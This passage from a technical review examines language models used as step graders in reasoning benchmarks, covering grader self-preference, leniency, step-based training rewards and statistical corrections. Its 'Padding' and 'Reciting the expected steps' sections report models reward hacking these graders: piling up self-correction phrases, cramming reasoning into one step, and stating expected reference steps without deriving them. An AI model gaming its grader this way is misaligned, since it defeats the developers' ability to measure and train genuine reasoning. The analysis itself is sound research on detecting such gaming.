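MME-CoT and VCR-Bench use GPT-4o as the grader, and the best evidence about how well it grades comes from outside those benchmarks. In tests by Do and colleagues, GPT-4o had a macro-F1 of 0.80 for correctness on the harder mathematics problems when it could see the whole solution. Those solutions came from older models and had no images, so GPT-4o may do worse on MME-CoT's questions. MM-THEBench uses Qwen3-32B, which rejected only 36% of the false steps in Hard2Verify. That figure is weak evidence about MM-THEBench's recall scores, because the grader there compares the solution with a list of reference steps, which should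 be easier.

The grader's error rates also depend on the prompt, the subject and the models that wrote the solutions. In Hard2Verify, for instance, all three models that graded one another's solutions caught Claude Sonnet 4's mistakes more easily than those of the two stronger models. A grader tested on weak models' solutions may therefore miss more errors when a benchmark adds stronger models, which would inflate those models' precision scores.

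## Bias, instability and exploitation of the grader

A grader's errors often favor some models over others, which can distort a ranking. If the errors were spread evenly across models, a grader that misjudged one step in ten would have little effect on the ranking. A grader may score its own solutions too highly or change its verdicts when the prompt changes, and a model trained on its scores can learn to write whatever scores highly.

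### Self-preference

Self-preference is a grader's tendency to score its own text, or text from its model family, too highly. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of how language models rank medical answers, suggests that models from one family may share writing styles, reasoning patterns and standards for a good answer. Shared reasoning patterns could be especially harmful in step grading, because a grader that tends to make a certain mistake is likely to accept it in a solution.

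Azmi and colleagues tested for this bias in Sci-ρ, where GPT-5.4 grades its own solutions as well as those of four other models. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro regrade GPT-5.4's solutions with identical prompts. These are the results, in per cent:

| Subject | F1, graded by GPT-5.4 | F1, graded by Gemini | Worst-case F1, graded by GPT-5.4 | Worst-case F1, graded by Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 88.0 | 86.5 | 67.8 | 66.5 |
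| Physics | 92.2 | 92.4 | 79.2 | 76.7 |
| Chemistry | 93.4 | 93.2 | 79.0 | 77.7 |
| Biology | 81.1 | 80.0 | 60.3 | 55.0 |
| Computer science | 89.4 | 84.8 | 75.1 | 66.0 |

Scores drop most in computer science, by 4.6 points for F1 and 9.1 for worst-case F1. With Gemini as the grader, worst-case F1 is still 15.5 to 25.0 points below average F1 in every subject, so the main finding holds. GPT-5.4 also seems likely to stay first, since it leads the other four models by at least 9.9 points in every subject, and by 26 in computer science.

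The test doesn't show how much of each drop is due to self-preference. Gemini 2.5 Pro may be stricter with every model. It may also reject some sound steps by mistake, since it solves fewer of the computer science problems itself (91.2%, against GPT-5.4's 95.4%). Having both graders score a third model's solutions would help separate these explanations. If that model's score also fell by about 4.6 points with Gemini as the grader, there would be no sign that GPT-5.4 favours its own solutions.

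Azmi and colleagues argue that their task leaves less room for self-preference than the open-ended comparisons where researchers usually observe it. The grader has a reference solution and only decides whether the model's solution covers a reference step or whether a model step is valid. The argument is stronger for recall than for precision, because precision also depends on steps that are not in the reference.

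Graders can still favor their own responses when the task is narrow. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, studied graders that give a yes-or-no verdict on each of several criteria. On two benchmarks where software can check every verdict, some graders were over 50% more likely to wrongly pass a response on a criterion it failed if the response was their own. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark with more subjective criteria, self-preference shifted models' scores by up to 10 points. Neither task is step grading, and a worked reference solution may constrain a grader more than a list of criteria does.

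The effect on step precision grows with the number of false steps. Suppose a grader accepts every sound step, 20% of other models' false steps and 30% of its own. For ten-step solutions with three false steps, average precision would be 0.76 for the other models and 0.79 for the grader's own model. With one false step, the gap would be only 0.01. Self-preference of this kind therefore matters less for a model that makes few mistakes, which may be partly why GPT-5.4's F1 barely changed in physics and chemistry.

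On other tasks, results vary on whether graders favour their own model family, so the size of the bias on one task is a poor guide to its size on another. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, graders ranked their own family's answers 1.27 places higher than graders from other families ranked the same answers. Because the answers were the same, the gap can't be due to their quality, which *Who Judges Matters* (2026) warns can be confused with bias. But *CAREBench* (2026), a benchmark of child-safety risks, found no strong sign that its graders favoured their own families.

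Bias is a greater concern in THINK-Bench than in Sci-ρ because Claude 3.7 Sonnet drafted the reference steps, graded the solutions and was one of the 11 models tested. The reference steps probably reflect Claude's own way of dividing up a problem, which would raise its recall, and as the grader it may favour its own solutions. It could also make the same mistake in all three roles and so earn credit for a false step.

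Despite these possible advantages, Claude ranks only fourth for recall (81.3%) and fifth for precision (86.3%) in Li and colleagues' results, although it ranks second for final answers. These rankings are only mildly reassuring, because Claude's solutions are the shortest of any model's, averaging 943 tokens (less than a fifth of Qwen3-235B's), so it may state fewer of the reference steps. Claude might also have ranked lower still with another model's references and grading. If only the grader were changed, as Azmi and colleagues did, the references would still be Claude's.

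Bias is another reason to doubt this grader. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested graders for 12 kinds of bias on other tasks, and reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, though a strong model, is still highly susceptible to several of them.

### Leniency

A lenient grader reliably accepts sound steps but also accepts too many false ones. One possible cause is "fallacy oversight", a bias listed in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026), in which the grader ignores errors in the reasoning and considers only whether the final result is correct. For example, such a grader will accept a solution that correctly concludes that 3.8 is greater than 3.11, even if the reason given makes no sense.

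Rizvi, Zhu and Gurevych (2026), in *SPARE*, measured leniency in step grading. Their grader, the small open model Llama-3-8B, compares each step of a solution with a reference solution. On a small set of human-labelled solutions, it accepted 84% of the correct steps and rejected 70% of the incorrect ones. These figures cover only steps that the grader could check against a single reference step or sentence of the question.

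Rizvi and colleagues also tested a method in which a model continues the solution from each step several times, and the step is scored by how often the continuations reach the right answer, with no verdict from a grader. This method made the opposite kind of error. It rejected 85% of the incorrect steps but accepted only 67% of the correct ones, perhaps because a model can fail to finish a solution even from a correct step.

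A lenient grader raises the scores of weak models more than those of strong ones, because weak models make more mistakes for it to miss. With the 84% and 70% rates above, a true gap of 30 points in precision would be measured as about 16.

Some graders are not lenient, and a grader can be lenient on one criterion but not on another. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) compared three graders with people on the steps of legal reasoning in human rights cases. Claude Opus 4.7 rated the steps' comprehensiveness slightly lower than people did, and the solutions' conciseness lower by a wider margin. DeepSeek V4 Pro was close to people on comprehensiveness but more lenient on conciseness. GPT-5.5 was almost neither lenient nor harsh on either criterion, relative to people.

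In some other kinds of grading, graders are more often too lenient than too strict. *OSReward* (2026) tested graders that decide whether an AI agent has completed a computer task. Wrong acceptances outnumbered wrong rejections by three to one across all graders, and by about two to one for the strongest. The most common mistake was accepting an incomplete task as a success. A step grader makes a similar mistake if it credits a reference step that the solution only partly reaches.

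### Prompt wording and repeated runs

The wording of the prompt can change how leniently a grader judges steps. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) compared 60 combinations of prompt, rating scale and model. Accuracy was high throughout, between 92.7% and 98.3%, but the graders' leniency rate was 81.3% with a basic prompt and 52.4% with a long, detailed one. Reducing a model's reasoning effort had little effect on either measure.

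A prompt can change a grader's leniency with little effect on its accuracy if most items are easy to judge and the prompt mainly affects the borderline ones. These results are not from step grading, but step grading has many borderline cases, such as QVQ's correct proportion for a triangle it had named wrongly. Two prompts could agree with experts equally often and still produce different average scores.

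Rankings may be less sensitive to the prompt. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* found that rankings made with five explicit criteria and rankings made with none agreed on which of two answers was better 91.5% of the time. A grader can become stricter without changing the order of the answers, but its step recall and precision will still change, because both depend on how many steps it accepts.

A grader may give different verdicts on the same prompt because language models usually generate text with some randomness. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured this for step grading by having the open model GPT-OSS-20B grade each of ten solutions ten times. Its verdicts on whether a solution met a listed item agreed across runs at a rate of 0.983. At that rate, if disagreements were independent, two runs on a five-item list would differ on at least one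 verdict about 8% of the time.

The same grader agreed with people on only 89.3% of items in a larger sample. Most of its errors therefore probably recur in every run, so repeating the grading would not reveal them. Its random errors should largely average out over hundreds of problems, though less so in worst-case F1.

### Long solutions, long lists and new graders

A long solution gives the grader more text to search, and a long reference list gives it more verdicts to keep track of. Sci-ρ's prompts require a verdict for every step number, in case the grader would otherwise skip some.

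Rizvi and colleagues found that grading is harder when the grader has to combine several steps, for instance because the model merged three reference steps into one. In these cases, which made up about a fifth of the labelled steps, the grader accepted 81% of correct steps, down from 84%, and rejected 67% of incorrect steps, down from 70%. The drop is small, and it reflects the effect of how the steps correspond, not the effect of how long the solution or the list is.

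*DRT* (Xu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared three graders on solutions with an average of 7.52 reference steps. Each grader reported how many of the reference steps a solution matched. The counts from GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash differed from those of Qwen3-235B by an average of 1.06 to 1.66 steps. Replacing Qwen3-235B with either of the other graders would therefore change the recall of a typical solution by roughly 14 to 22 points. Xu and colleagues asked the graders for totals instead of a verdict on each step, which may add to the disagreement and makes it hard to trace.

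A benchmark's grader can also change unintentionally if a provider updates the model behind a name. Azmi and colleagues list GPT-5.4 under a dated version but Gemini 2.5 Pro only under its general name, so someone who repeats their work later might get a different Gemini model.

The closest measurements of this effect come from deliberately switching graders, which is probably a larger change than most updates. Suppose a benchmark has published GPT-5.4's computer science F1 as 89.4, and an update then makes the grader as strict as Gemini 2.5 Pro. A new model that scores 87 with the updated grader would seem worse than GPT-5.4, even though the same grader would give GPT-5.4's solutions only 84.8.

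### How step scores become training rewards

Developers can also use step scores to train models. In reinforcement learning, a model typically writes several solutions to the same problem, and training makes the solutions with above-average rewards more likely. If the reward depends only on the final answer, every step in a solution gets the same credit. Xie and colleagues checked 1,000 solutions by Qwen3-8B and found that 18.2% of the steps in solutions with right answers were wrong, while 49.9% of the steps in solutions with wrong answers were correct. Rewarding only the answer reinforces the wrong steps in solutions with right answers and discourages the correct steps in the others.

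The SRaR method gives each problem a list averaging 7.5 items. Most are reference steps, and the others are common mistakes, optional insights and the final answer. In one problem, x + 1/y = 3 and y + 1/x = 4, and the model must find xy + 1/(xy). The three reference steps are to multiply the equations to get 12, expand the product to xy + 2 + 1/(xy), and conclude that the answer is 10. The listed mistake is leaving out the 2.

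The grader decides which items a solution meets and which of its steps each item belongs to. The reference steps share a reward of 0.8, so each is worth about 0.27 in this example. A listed mistake costs up to 1.0 and an optional insight earns up to 1.0. The training signal for a step is then:

Signal = (answer reward − mean answer reward) ÷ spread + (step reward − mean step reward) ÷ spread

The means and standard deviations come from the model's attempts at the same problem, including the current one. The answer reward also includes a small amount for following the required format.

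DRT trains a model to reason about images in short symbolic notes. Its main reward is 0.9 for a right answer, or 0.8 × step recall for a wrong one. If some of the matched steps rest on invented values or unsupported assumptions, the main reward falls by up to half. Xu and colleagues then add a bonus:

Bonus = 0.3 × recall × useful steps + 0.12 × recall × difficulty × extra exploration

"Useful steps" is the number of useful steps divided by the number of reference steps, capped at 1. "Extra exploration" is the number of valid steps beyond the reference solution, such as checks, divided by 4 and also capped at 1. "Difficulty" runs from 0 to 1 and rises with the length of the reference solution.

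SPARE uses step labels less directly. In one application, Rizvi and colleagues pair solutions so that one has both the right answer and a higher average step label, and train the model to prefer that one. The model writes these solutions before this training, so it can't adapt to the grader by trial and error as it could in the other two methods. The gains over pairs chosen by answer alone were small, for example from 23.1% to 23.4% on competition mathematics.

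### Padding

If a grader rewards visible effort, a model can increase its reward by writing more. Xie and colleagues report signs of this with an earlier method, Rubrics as Rewards (RaR), which combines all the verdicts into one reward for the whole solution. On the 2025 AIME, the average number of self-correction phrases per solution rose from 0.9 to 25.4 after training. In one case, a model corrected itself 63 times over 33,378 characters and ran out of space before giving an answer.

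They call this reward hacking, meaning the model raises its reward without doing the task better. The evidence for this is mixed. By their broader definition of looping, which also counts repeated headings and paragraphs, the untrained model looped in 56.8% of solutions and the RaR model in 48.1%. RaR also raised average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks from 53.4% to 69.0%, so the training was useful even if some of the text it added was not useful. With SRaR, looping fell to 26.5% and accuracy reached 72.5%, but the average solution still had 14.8 self-correction phrases.

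When Xie and colleagues removed the comparison between step rewards from SRaR, items that every solution met still earned credit. The model started putting all its reasoning into a single "Step 1", which received the credit for the whole list, and accuracy fell to 56.8%. With the comparison in place, an item earns nothing if every attempt meets it in the same step. They acknowledge that a model could still pack several operations into one step, but expect this to make the reward less precise rather than larger.

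DRT limits padding directly. The bonus for extra exploration stops growing after four steps. It is zero for problems with short reference solutions and never exceeds 0.12, much less than the 0.9 for a right answer. The grader's instructions exclude filler, repetition and artificially divided steps, and a separate rule penalises any part of the notes longer than 15 tokens.

These limits seem to work, but they depend on the grader. Adding the whole bonus lengthened the average response from 170 to 207 tokens and raised accuracy from 66.1% to 67.2%. When Xu and colleagues repeated the training with smaller Qwen models as graders, responses grew longer, reaching 449 tokens with the 8-billion-parameter model, and accuracy fell to 63.5%. A weak grader may fail to distinguish useful steps from redundant ones and so reward both. Longer responses aren't necessarily padded, however, since training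 with GPT-5.5 as the grader also gave longer responses (260 tokens) but slightly higher accuracy (67.5%).

### Reciting the expected steps

A model could also learn which steps usually appear on reference lists for a type of problem and state them without deriving them. A stated result earns credit under recall, and a grader can't always distinguish a result the model derived from one it only stated.

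DRT's reward makes the reference steps worth almost as much as the answer. Suppose the reference has eight steps. A solution that reaches seven of them, has no other useful steps and gets the answer wrong earns 0.70 + 0.23 = 0.93, before any reward for format. A solution that gets the right answer without matching any reference step earns 0.90. If it matched only the last one, it would earn at most 0.94 without extra exploration, about the same as the first solution. A right answer that follows the reference throughout earns 1.20, so training pushes the model towards the reference route.

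The deduction for unsupported steps is DRT's main defence against recitation. But these steps still count as matched, and in the published formula the deduction doesn't apply to the bonus. A solution with the right answer and eight matched but unsupported steps could therefore earn up to 0.45 + 0.30 = 0.75. The defence also fails whenever the grader misses that a step is unsupported.

SRaR's comparison between solutions reduces the reward for reciting a step once every attempt recites it, but a solution still gains by reciting a step that the others leave out. A solution can also gain overall by gaming the list, because the method adds the answer and step rewards together. If a wrong answer contributes −1 and a step that has fooled the grader contributes +1.5, the total for that step is +0.5, and training makes that step more likely. Xie and colleagues go too far when they say that keeping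 the two rewards separate prevents this.

Having other models grade the solutions as training proceeds can help detect exploitation. Xu and colleagues did this with 1,000 questions and 16 solutions to each. At the start of training, the average reward GPT-5.5 gave was 0.002 below that of Qwen3-235B, the grader used in training. By the end it was 0.053 below. Gemini 3.5 Flash's average went from 0.016 above Qwen's to 0.029 below.

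Xu and colleagues emphasise that the graders still agreed closely, with correlations of about 0.94 between their rewards. But Qwen's average reward rose by 0.318 during training, while the other two graders' rose by 0.267 and 0.273. This growing gap is what one would expect if the model had learned to score well with Qwen in particular, in which case around 15% of the apparent improvement was specific to the training grader. Most of the improvement was probably real, since average accuracy on five benchmarks was also higher with the full reward (67.2%) than with a reward for only the answer and format (64.5%).

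## How grader error can be reduced and corrected

Benchmark makers can design their grading to produce fewer wrong verdicts, and can estimate how many remain and adjust the scores. The design matters more, because the adjustment becomes very imprecise when a grader misses most false steps.

### Leaving less to the grader

Software should make every grading decision it can make reliably, because it gives the same verdict every time and favours no model family. EngTrace does this for recall by searching for values before it uses a language model.

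The software's settings also need testing. Gull and colleagues tried several versions of their arithmetic check on the expert-labelled solutions with correct answers. When the check compared each result with the digits the model displayed, 82% of the steps it flagged were wrong, and it caught 43% of all the wrong steps. When it allowed an error of 1%, these figures fell to 17% and 4%, because most slips in these solutions are within that tolerance.

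Software can also compare algebraic answers by evaluating both expressions at a set of sample points. In a small test on answers that weren't used to design the method, it accepted 84% of those that experts judged correct and none of those they judged wrong.

The grader should get a narrow question about whatever the software can't settle. Giving it the correct value, as EngTrace does for each missing milestone, probably helps. But Gull and colleagues don't report testing the grader on the same milestones without their values, so their study doesn't measure the benefit.

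Software should clear a step only for the property it has checked. In one design that Gull and colleagues tried, graders saw only the steps that software could not match to the reference. A step that misstates a rule but has correct numbers usually matches, so the graders rarely saw such steps, and this design caught 9 of 60 planted misstatements. Another design sent a grader every step that had passed the arithmetic check, and it caught 19 of 60. The two designs used different graders, which may explain part of the difference.

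### Outside graders and panels

EngTrace uses none of the eleven models it ranks as a grader, and its main grader, MiMo-V2.5-Pro, comes from a family with no ranked models. This removes the most obvious source of self-preference. To test whether the choice of grader still mattered, Gull and colleagues had Grok 4.6, from a third family, regrade 201 solutions. The changes in the models' recall ranged from −0.018 to +0.019, and every 95% interval included zero.

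Using graders from outside the tested models' families also brought almost no measured gain. The step-matching design scored 0.379 with two graders from those families and 0.378 with three from outside them. Removing the grader from a tested model's own family changed that model's score by at most 0.006, no more than removing one of the other graders did. But these graders accepted nearly all the incorrect steps they judged, so bias could do little to reduce their accuracy. Using an outside grader is a sensible and easy precaution, but it doesn't make up for poor error detection.

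Taking a majority vote among several graders can make error detection worse. Suppose three graders each accept 98% of sound steps and reject 33% of false ones, and their mistakes are independent. A majority vote would reject only about 25% of false steps, because at least two graders must reject the same step. Rejecting any step that at least one grader rejects would catch 70% of false steps and still accept 94% of sound ones. Real graders often miss the same errors, so the gain would be smaller in practice.

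A panel also can't remove a bias that its members share. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) describes an analysis of 860 written student responses that used an ensemble of graders, a separate validation set and two human raters. The graders reached "substantial agreement" with people, but the raw scores still produced a highly significant difference that did not exist.

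Cost may limit how many graders a benchmark can use. Hwang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B to reproduce GPT-4o's judgements about the facts in a solution. In pilot tests, it reached an F1 of 96.3% for judging whether a fact was accurate and 94.7% for finding a reference fact in the solution, close to GPT-4o's own performance. The trained model makes repeated grading much cheaper, but it will probably also learn GPT-4o's mistakes.

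### Quotations and planted errors

A prompt can require the grader to quote the passage that supports each verdict. For recall, software can then confirm that the passage appears in the solution, and a person can check in seconds whether it matches the reference step. This should mainly reduce false credit for steps that the solution never reaches. It should help less with precision, since a grader can quote "R = P/A" accurately without noticing that the formula should be R = A/P, and there is no passage to quote when the error is a missing case in a proof. Gull and colleagues did not test required quotations, so the gain can't be estimated from their results.

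Planted errors show how many mistakes get through, though they don't prevent them. Azmi and colleagues tested their translators by planting errors in 40 of the 606 problem descriptions, and anyone who missed them had to revise their work. A benchmark could test its grader the same way by adding altered steps to every batch of solutions, along with the original versions to detect false alarms. A sudden drop in the share of altered steps the grader catches would reveal that a provider had changed the model.

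A test with planted errors needs a fair number of them to measure the catch rate precisely. In EngTrace, for example, GPT-5 caught 20 of 60 misstated rules, so the 95% interval for its catch rate is about 23% to 46%. Planted errors can also be easier or harder to detect than the errors that models make naturally, so they are better for monitoring a grader than for estimating its specificity in ordinary use.

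### Correcting a score for known error rates

If the grader's sensitivity (Se) and specificity (Sp) are known, simple algebra can recover the true score. Let R be the true recall. The grader credits a share Se of the steps that the solution reaches, and wrongly credits a share 1 − Sp of those it doesn't reach:

Observed recall = R × Se + (1 − R) × (1 − Sp)

Solving for R gives:

R = (observed recall + Sp − 1) ÷ (Se + Sp − 1)

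Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language-model graders. The denominator, Se + Sp − 1, is called Youden's J, and it is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth.

The same formula works for precision, with sound steps in place of reached ones. These two cases use plausible error rates for each score:

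| Score | Se | Sp | J | True values | Observed values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.90 and 0.60 | 0.875 and 0.65 |
| Precision | 0.98 | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.95 and 0.80 | 0.96 and 0.92 |

For the weaker model, the grader correctly credits 0.60 × 0.95 = 0.57 of the reference steps and mistakenly credits another 0.40 × 0.20 = 0.08, so the measured recall is 0.65. The correction gives the true recall, (0.65 + 0.80 − 1) ÷ 0.75 = 0.60.

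The observed gap between two models is J times the true gap. In the recall example, a gap of 30 points shrinks to 22.5, which still separates the models clearly. In the precision example, a gap of 15 points shrinks to about 5. The specificity of 0.33 in that example is GPT-5's catch rate for misstated rules. Graders catch calculation slips more often, so the distortion will usually be less severe.

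A low J also makes the correction imprecise, because dividing by J magnifies every error in the inputs. If the 60 planted errors were the only evidence for the specificity of 0.33, its interval would be 0.23 to 0.46, and an observed precision of 0.918 could correspond to a true precision anywhere from about 0.70 to 0.86. The formula can also give values below 0 or above 1, so Lee and colleagues cut off their intervals at those limits. With these error rates, for example, an observed precision of 0.99 becomes 1.03.

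### When error rates differ between models

The correction assumes that the grader's error rates are the same for every model and every kind of step, and that experts measured them on solutions similar to those in the benchmark. All of these assumptions can be false. For example, if a grader detects calculation errors more often than misstated rules, its average specificity depends on which kind of error a model tends to make.

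Self-preference breaks the assumption, and the correction then makes the comparison between models less accurate. Suppose two models both have a true precision of 0.80, and one of them is also the grader. It rejects 33% of the other model's false steps but only 23% of its own. The observed scores are 0.918 for the other model and 0.938 for the grader's own steps. Correcting both with a specificity of 0.33 gives 0.80 and about 0.86, which widens the grader's false lead from 2 points to more than 6.

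Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a much larger effect in real data. Two graders judged the answers of Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to questions from MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam with a known answer key. In biology, Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen, but the raw verdicts from one grader, Mistral Large, put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates widened that deficit to 33.0 points (95% interval 19.4 to 49.3). The grader's J was 0.38 for Qwen but only 0.09 for Gemma. Self-preference can't explain this, because Mistral Large belongs to neither model's family.

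Measuring the error rates separately for each model avoids the false confidence of a shared correction, but it needs more labels and may leave very wide intervals. In the biology example, the interval ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. A shared correction can mislead even when the error rates look similar. In mathematics, the two models' J values did not differ significantly and their true accuracies were almost equal, yet the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero.

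Few benchmarks publish enough information for a reader to check this. Gull and colleagues tested their grader unusually thoroughly, but even they note that they did not measure its accuracy separately for each ranked model.

### Combining a few human labels with many machine verdicts

A grader that agrees closely with people still needs correction. In Arawjo's simulations of yes-or-no verdicts, a grader could have a kappa of 0.81 with human raters, conventionally called "almost perfect" agreement, and still produce a statistically significant difference in about 37% of comparisons where no real difference existed, when the rate should be 5%. A consistent grader adds little random noise, so even a small bias can look like a real effect.

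Arawjo recommends prediction-powered inference (PPI), which estimates the grader's bias directly from a random sample of human labels. In its simplest form:

Estimate = grader's average on all steps + (human average − grader's average on the labelled steps)

Suppose the grader credits 66% of all reference steps. On a random sample of those steps, it credits 65% and experts credit 60%. Subtracting the 5-point difference from 66% gives a corrected estimate of 61%. PPI++, a refinement of this method, gives the grader's verdicts less weight when they predict the human labels poorly, so a bad grader does little harm to the estimate.

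Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compared the two approaches mathematically and identified conditions under which PPI gives more precise estimates than the sensitivity and specificity correction. The difference can be large for step scores. The table applies the published formulas to the weaker model in each of the two cases above. It assumes that experts label 200 independent, randomly chosen steps and that the grader judges a practically unlimited number. The entries are 95% margins of error, in points:

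| True score | Human labels alone | Sensitivity and specificity correction | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall of 0.60 | ±6.8 | ±5.6 | ±4.3 |
| Precision of 0.80 | ±5.5 | ±10.9 | ±4.9 |

For recall, the grader is clearly worth using, since PPI++ makes 200 human labels as informative as about 490. For precision, PPI++ helps only slightly, making the 200 labels as informative as about 250. Correcting for the grader's sensitivity and specificity gives a worse estimate of precision than ignoring the grader and averaging the 200 labels.

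These results fit Arawjo's rule of thumb, which uses the squared correlation between the grader's verdicts and the human labels. Arawjo recommends a value of at least 0.4 and advises against using a grader below 0.2. In this example, the value is 0.59 for the recall grader and 0.20 for the precision grader. On Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two responses, Lee and colleagues found that none of the seven graders they tested was accurate enough for their correction to beat the same number of human labels alone. On an easier benchmark, GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough.

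A weakness of PPI is that the labels must come from the solutions under evaluation. In the recall case, the grader's average is 5 points too high for the weaker model (0.65 instead of 0.60) but 2.5 points too low for the stronger one (0.875 instead of 0.90). Applying the weaker model's adjustment to the stronger model would give 0.825. The sensitivity and specificity correction would still give 0.90, provided the grader's error rates were the same for both models. Lee and colleagues prefer it for this reason. But when a new model is added to a benchmark, there is no way to know in advance that the error rates will be the same, so labelling some of the new model's steps is safer.

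PPI can also give inaccurate estimates when the grader is very poor. In Fiedler's biology example, PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead but estimated its lead at 14.9 points, with an interval of 5.9 to 23.7. The true lead was 4.8 points, which is outside that interval.

Arawjo gives several practical rules for collecting the labels:

- Choose the items at random, not because they look difficult or the graders disagree on them.
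- Use different items to develop the grader's prompt. Adjusting the prompt after looking at its mistakes on the labelled items makes it seem more accurate than it is.
- Collect at least 30 human labels for each model or condition, and don't report corrected results with fewer than 15.

Thirty steps are too few to measure specificity when most steps are sound. If the true precision is 0.95, a random sample of 200 steps contains only about ten false ones.

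Most prediction-powered inference methods assume that earlier results don't influence which items people label. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) extends the approach to rankings in which earlier human preferences help determine which pair of models to compare next. This could eventually let benchmark designers direct their labelling budget to where it reduces uncertainty most.

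### Why steps are not independent

The margins in the table above are too narrow if the labelled steps come from few solutions, because errors within a solution are often related. One multiplication error or misread number can make every later step false. The grader may misjudge several steps if it misunderstands the problem, and a correct solution may miss many reference steps if the reference follows an unusual route.

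Correlation between steps in the same solution can greatly widen a confidence interval. Suppose a model solves 100 problems in ten steps each, and 80% of the steps are sound. Treating the 1,000 steps as independent gives a 95% margin of ±2.5 points. If all ten steps in a solution were always right or wrong together, there would be only 100 independent observations, and the margin would be ±7.8 points. The margin for real solutions falls between these two values.

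Benchmarks built from templates have another layer of dependence. A model that misunderstands one of the 15 versions of an EngTrace problem may well fail the others. Gull and colleagues therefore calculate intervals by resampling whole templates, a form of the bootstrap:

1. Draw 150 templates at random from the 150 in the benchmark, allowing repeats.
2. Keep every version of each drawn template and calculate the model's average score.
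3. Repeat this 10,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the averages.

Claude Sonnet 5's recall of 0.922 has an interval of 0.902 to 0.942. Gull and colleagues compare two models by taking the difference between their scores on each template, which removes much of the variation due to some templates being harder than others. By this method, 36 pairs of models differ significantly on final answers, compared with 45 under a test that treats all 2,250 problems as independent.

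The bootstrap is less reliable for small benchmarks. In one of Arawjo's tests with 20 items, intervals that should have contained the true difference 95% of the time did so only 88% of the time. Arawjo advises against bootstrap intervals with fewer than 100 items. EngTrace has enough templates overall, but only 30 in each branch of engineering. Sci-ρ has 52 in computer science and 23 in biology.

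Resampling templates also doesn't account for a grader that is too lenient everywhere, because every resample contains the same lenient verdicts. The interval for a corrected score must also include the uncertainty in the human labels. Fiedler does this by resampling the labelled items and the test items separately. For step scores, both resamples should draw whole problems or templates, so it is better for experts to label a few steps from many problems than every step from a few.

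### What a published step score should disclose

Arawjo cites a count in which only 16% of more than 400 benchmark papers reported any statistics. Arawjo and Fiedler both offer reporting checklists for language-model graders. Adapted to step scores, with the scoring rules added, the main items are:

- Which text the benchmark grades, how it splits that text into steps, and the average number of steps per solution
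- Who wrote and checked the reference steps, and whether they include the final answer
- How the scores treat unlisted, repeated and corrected steps, and how they average over problems
- The grader's exact version, prompt and settings, its relation to the tested models, and the share of verdicts that come from software
- The grader's sensitivity and specificity, with intervals and the numbers of sound and false steps behind them, separately for each model if possible
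- How the benchmark's makers chose the steps for experts to label, how well the experts agreed, and whether anyone used the same steps to adjust the prompt
- The raw score, the corrected score and the method of correction, including whether all models share the same error rates
- The confidence interval, the unit of resampling, and which sources of uncertainty it covers

If J is low or differs between models, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim rather than choosing the method that gives the most favourable result. Benchmark makers should also publish the solutions and the individual verdicts, so that other researchers could label more steps and correct the scores without paying to run the models again.
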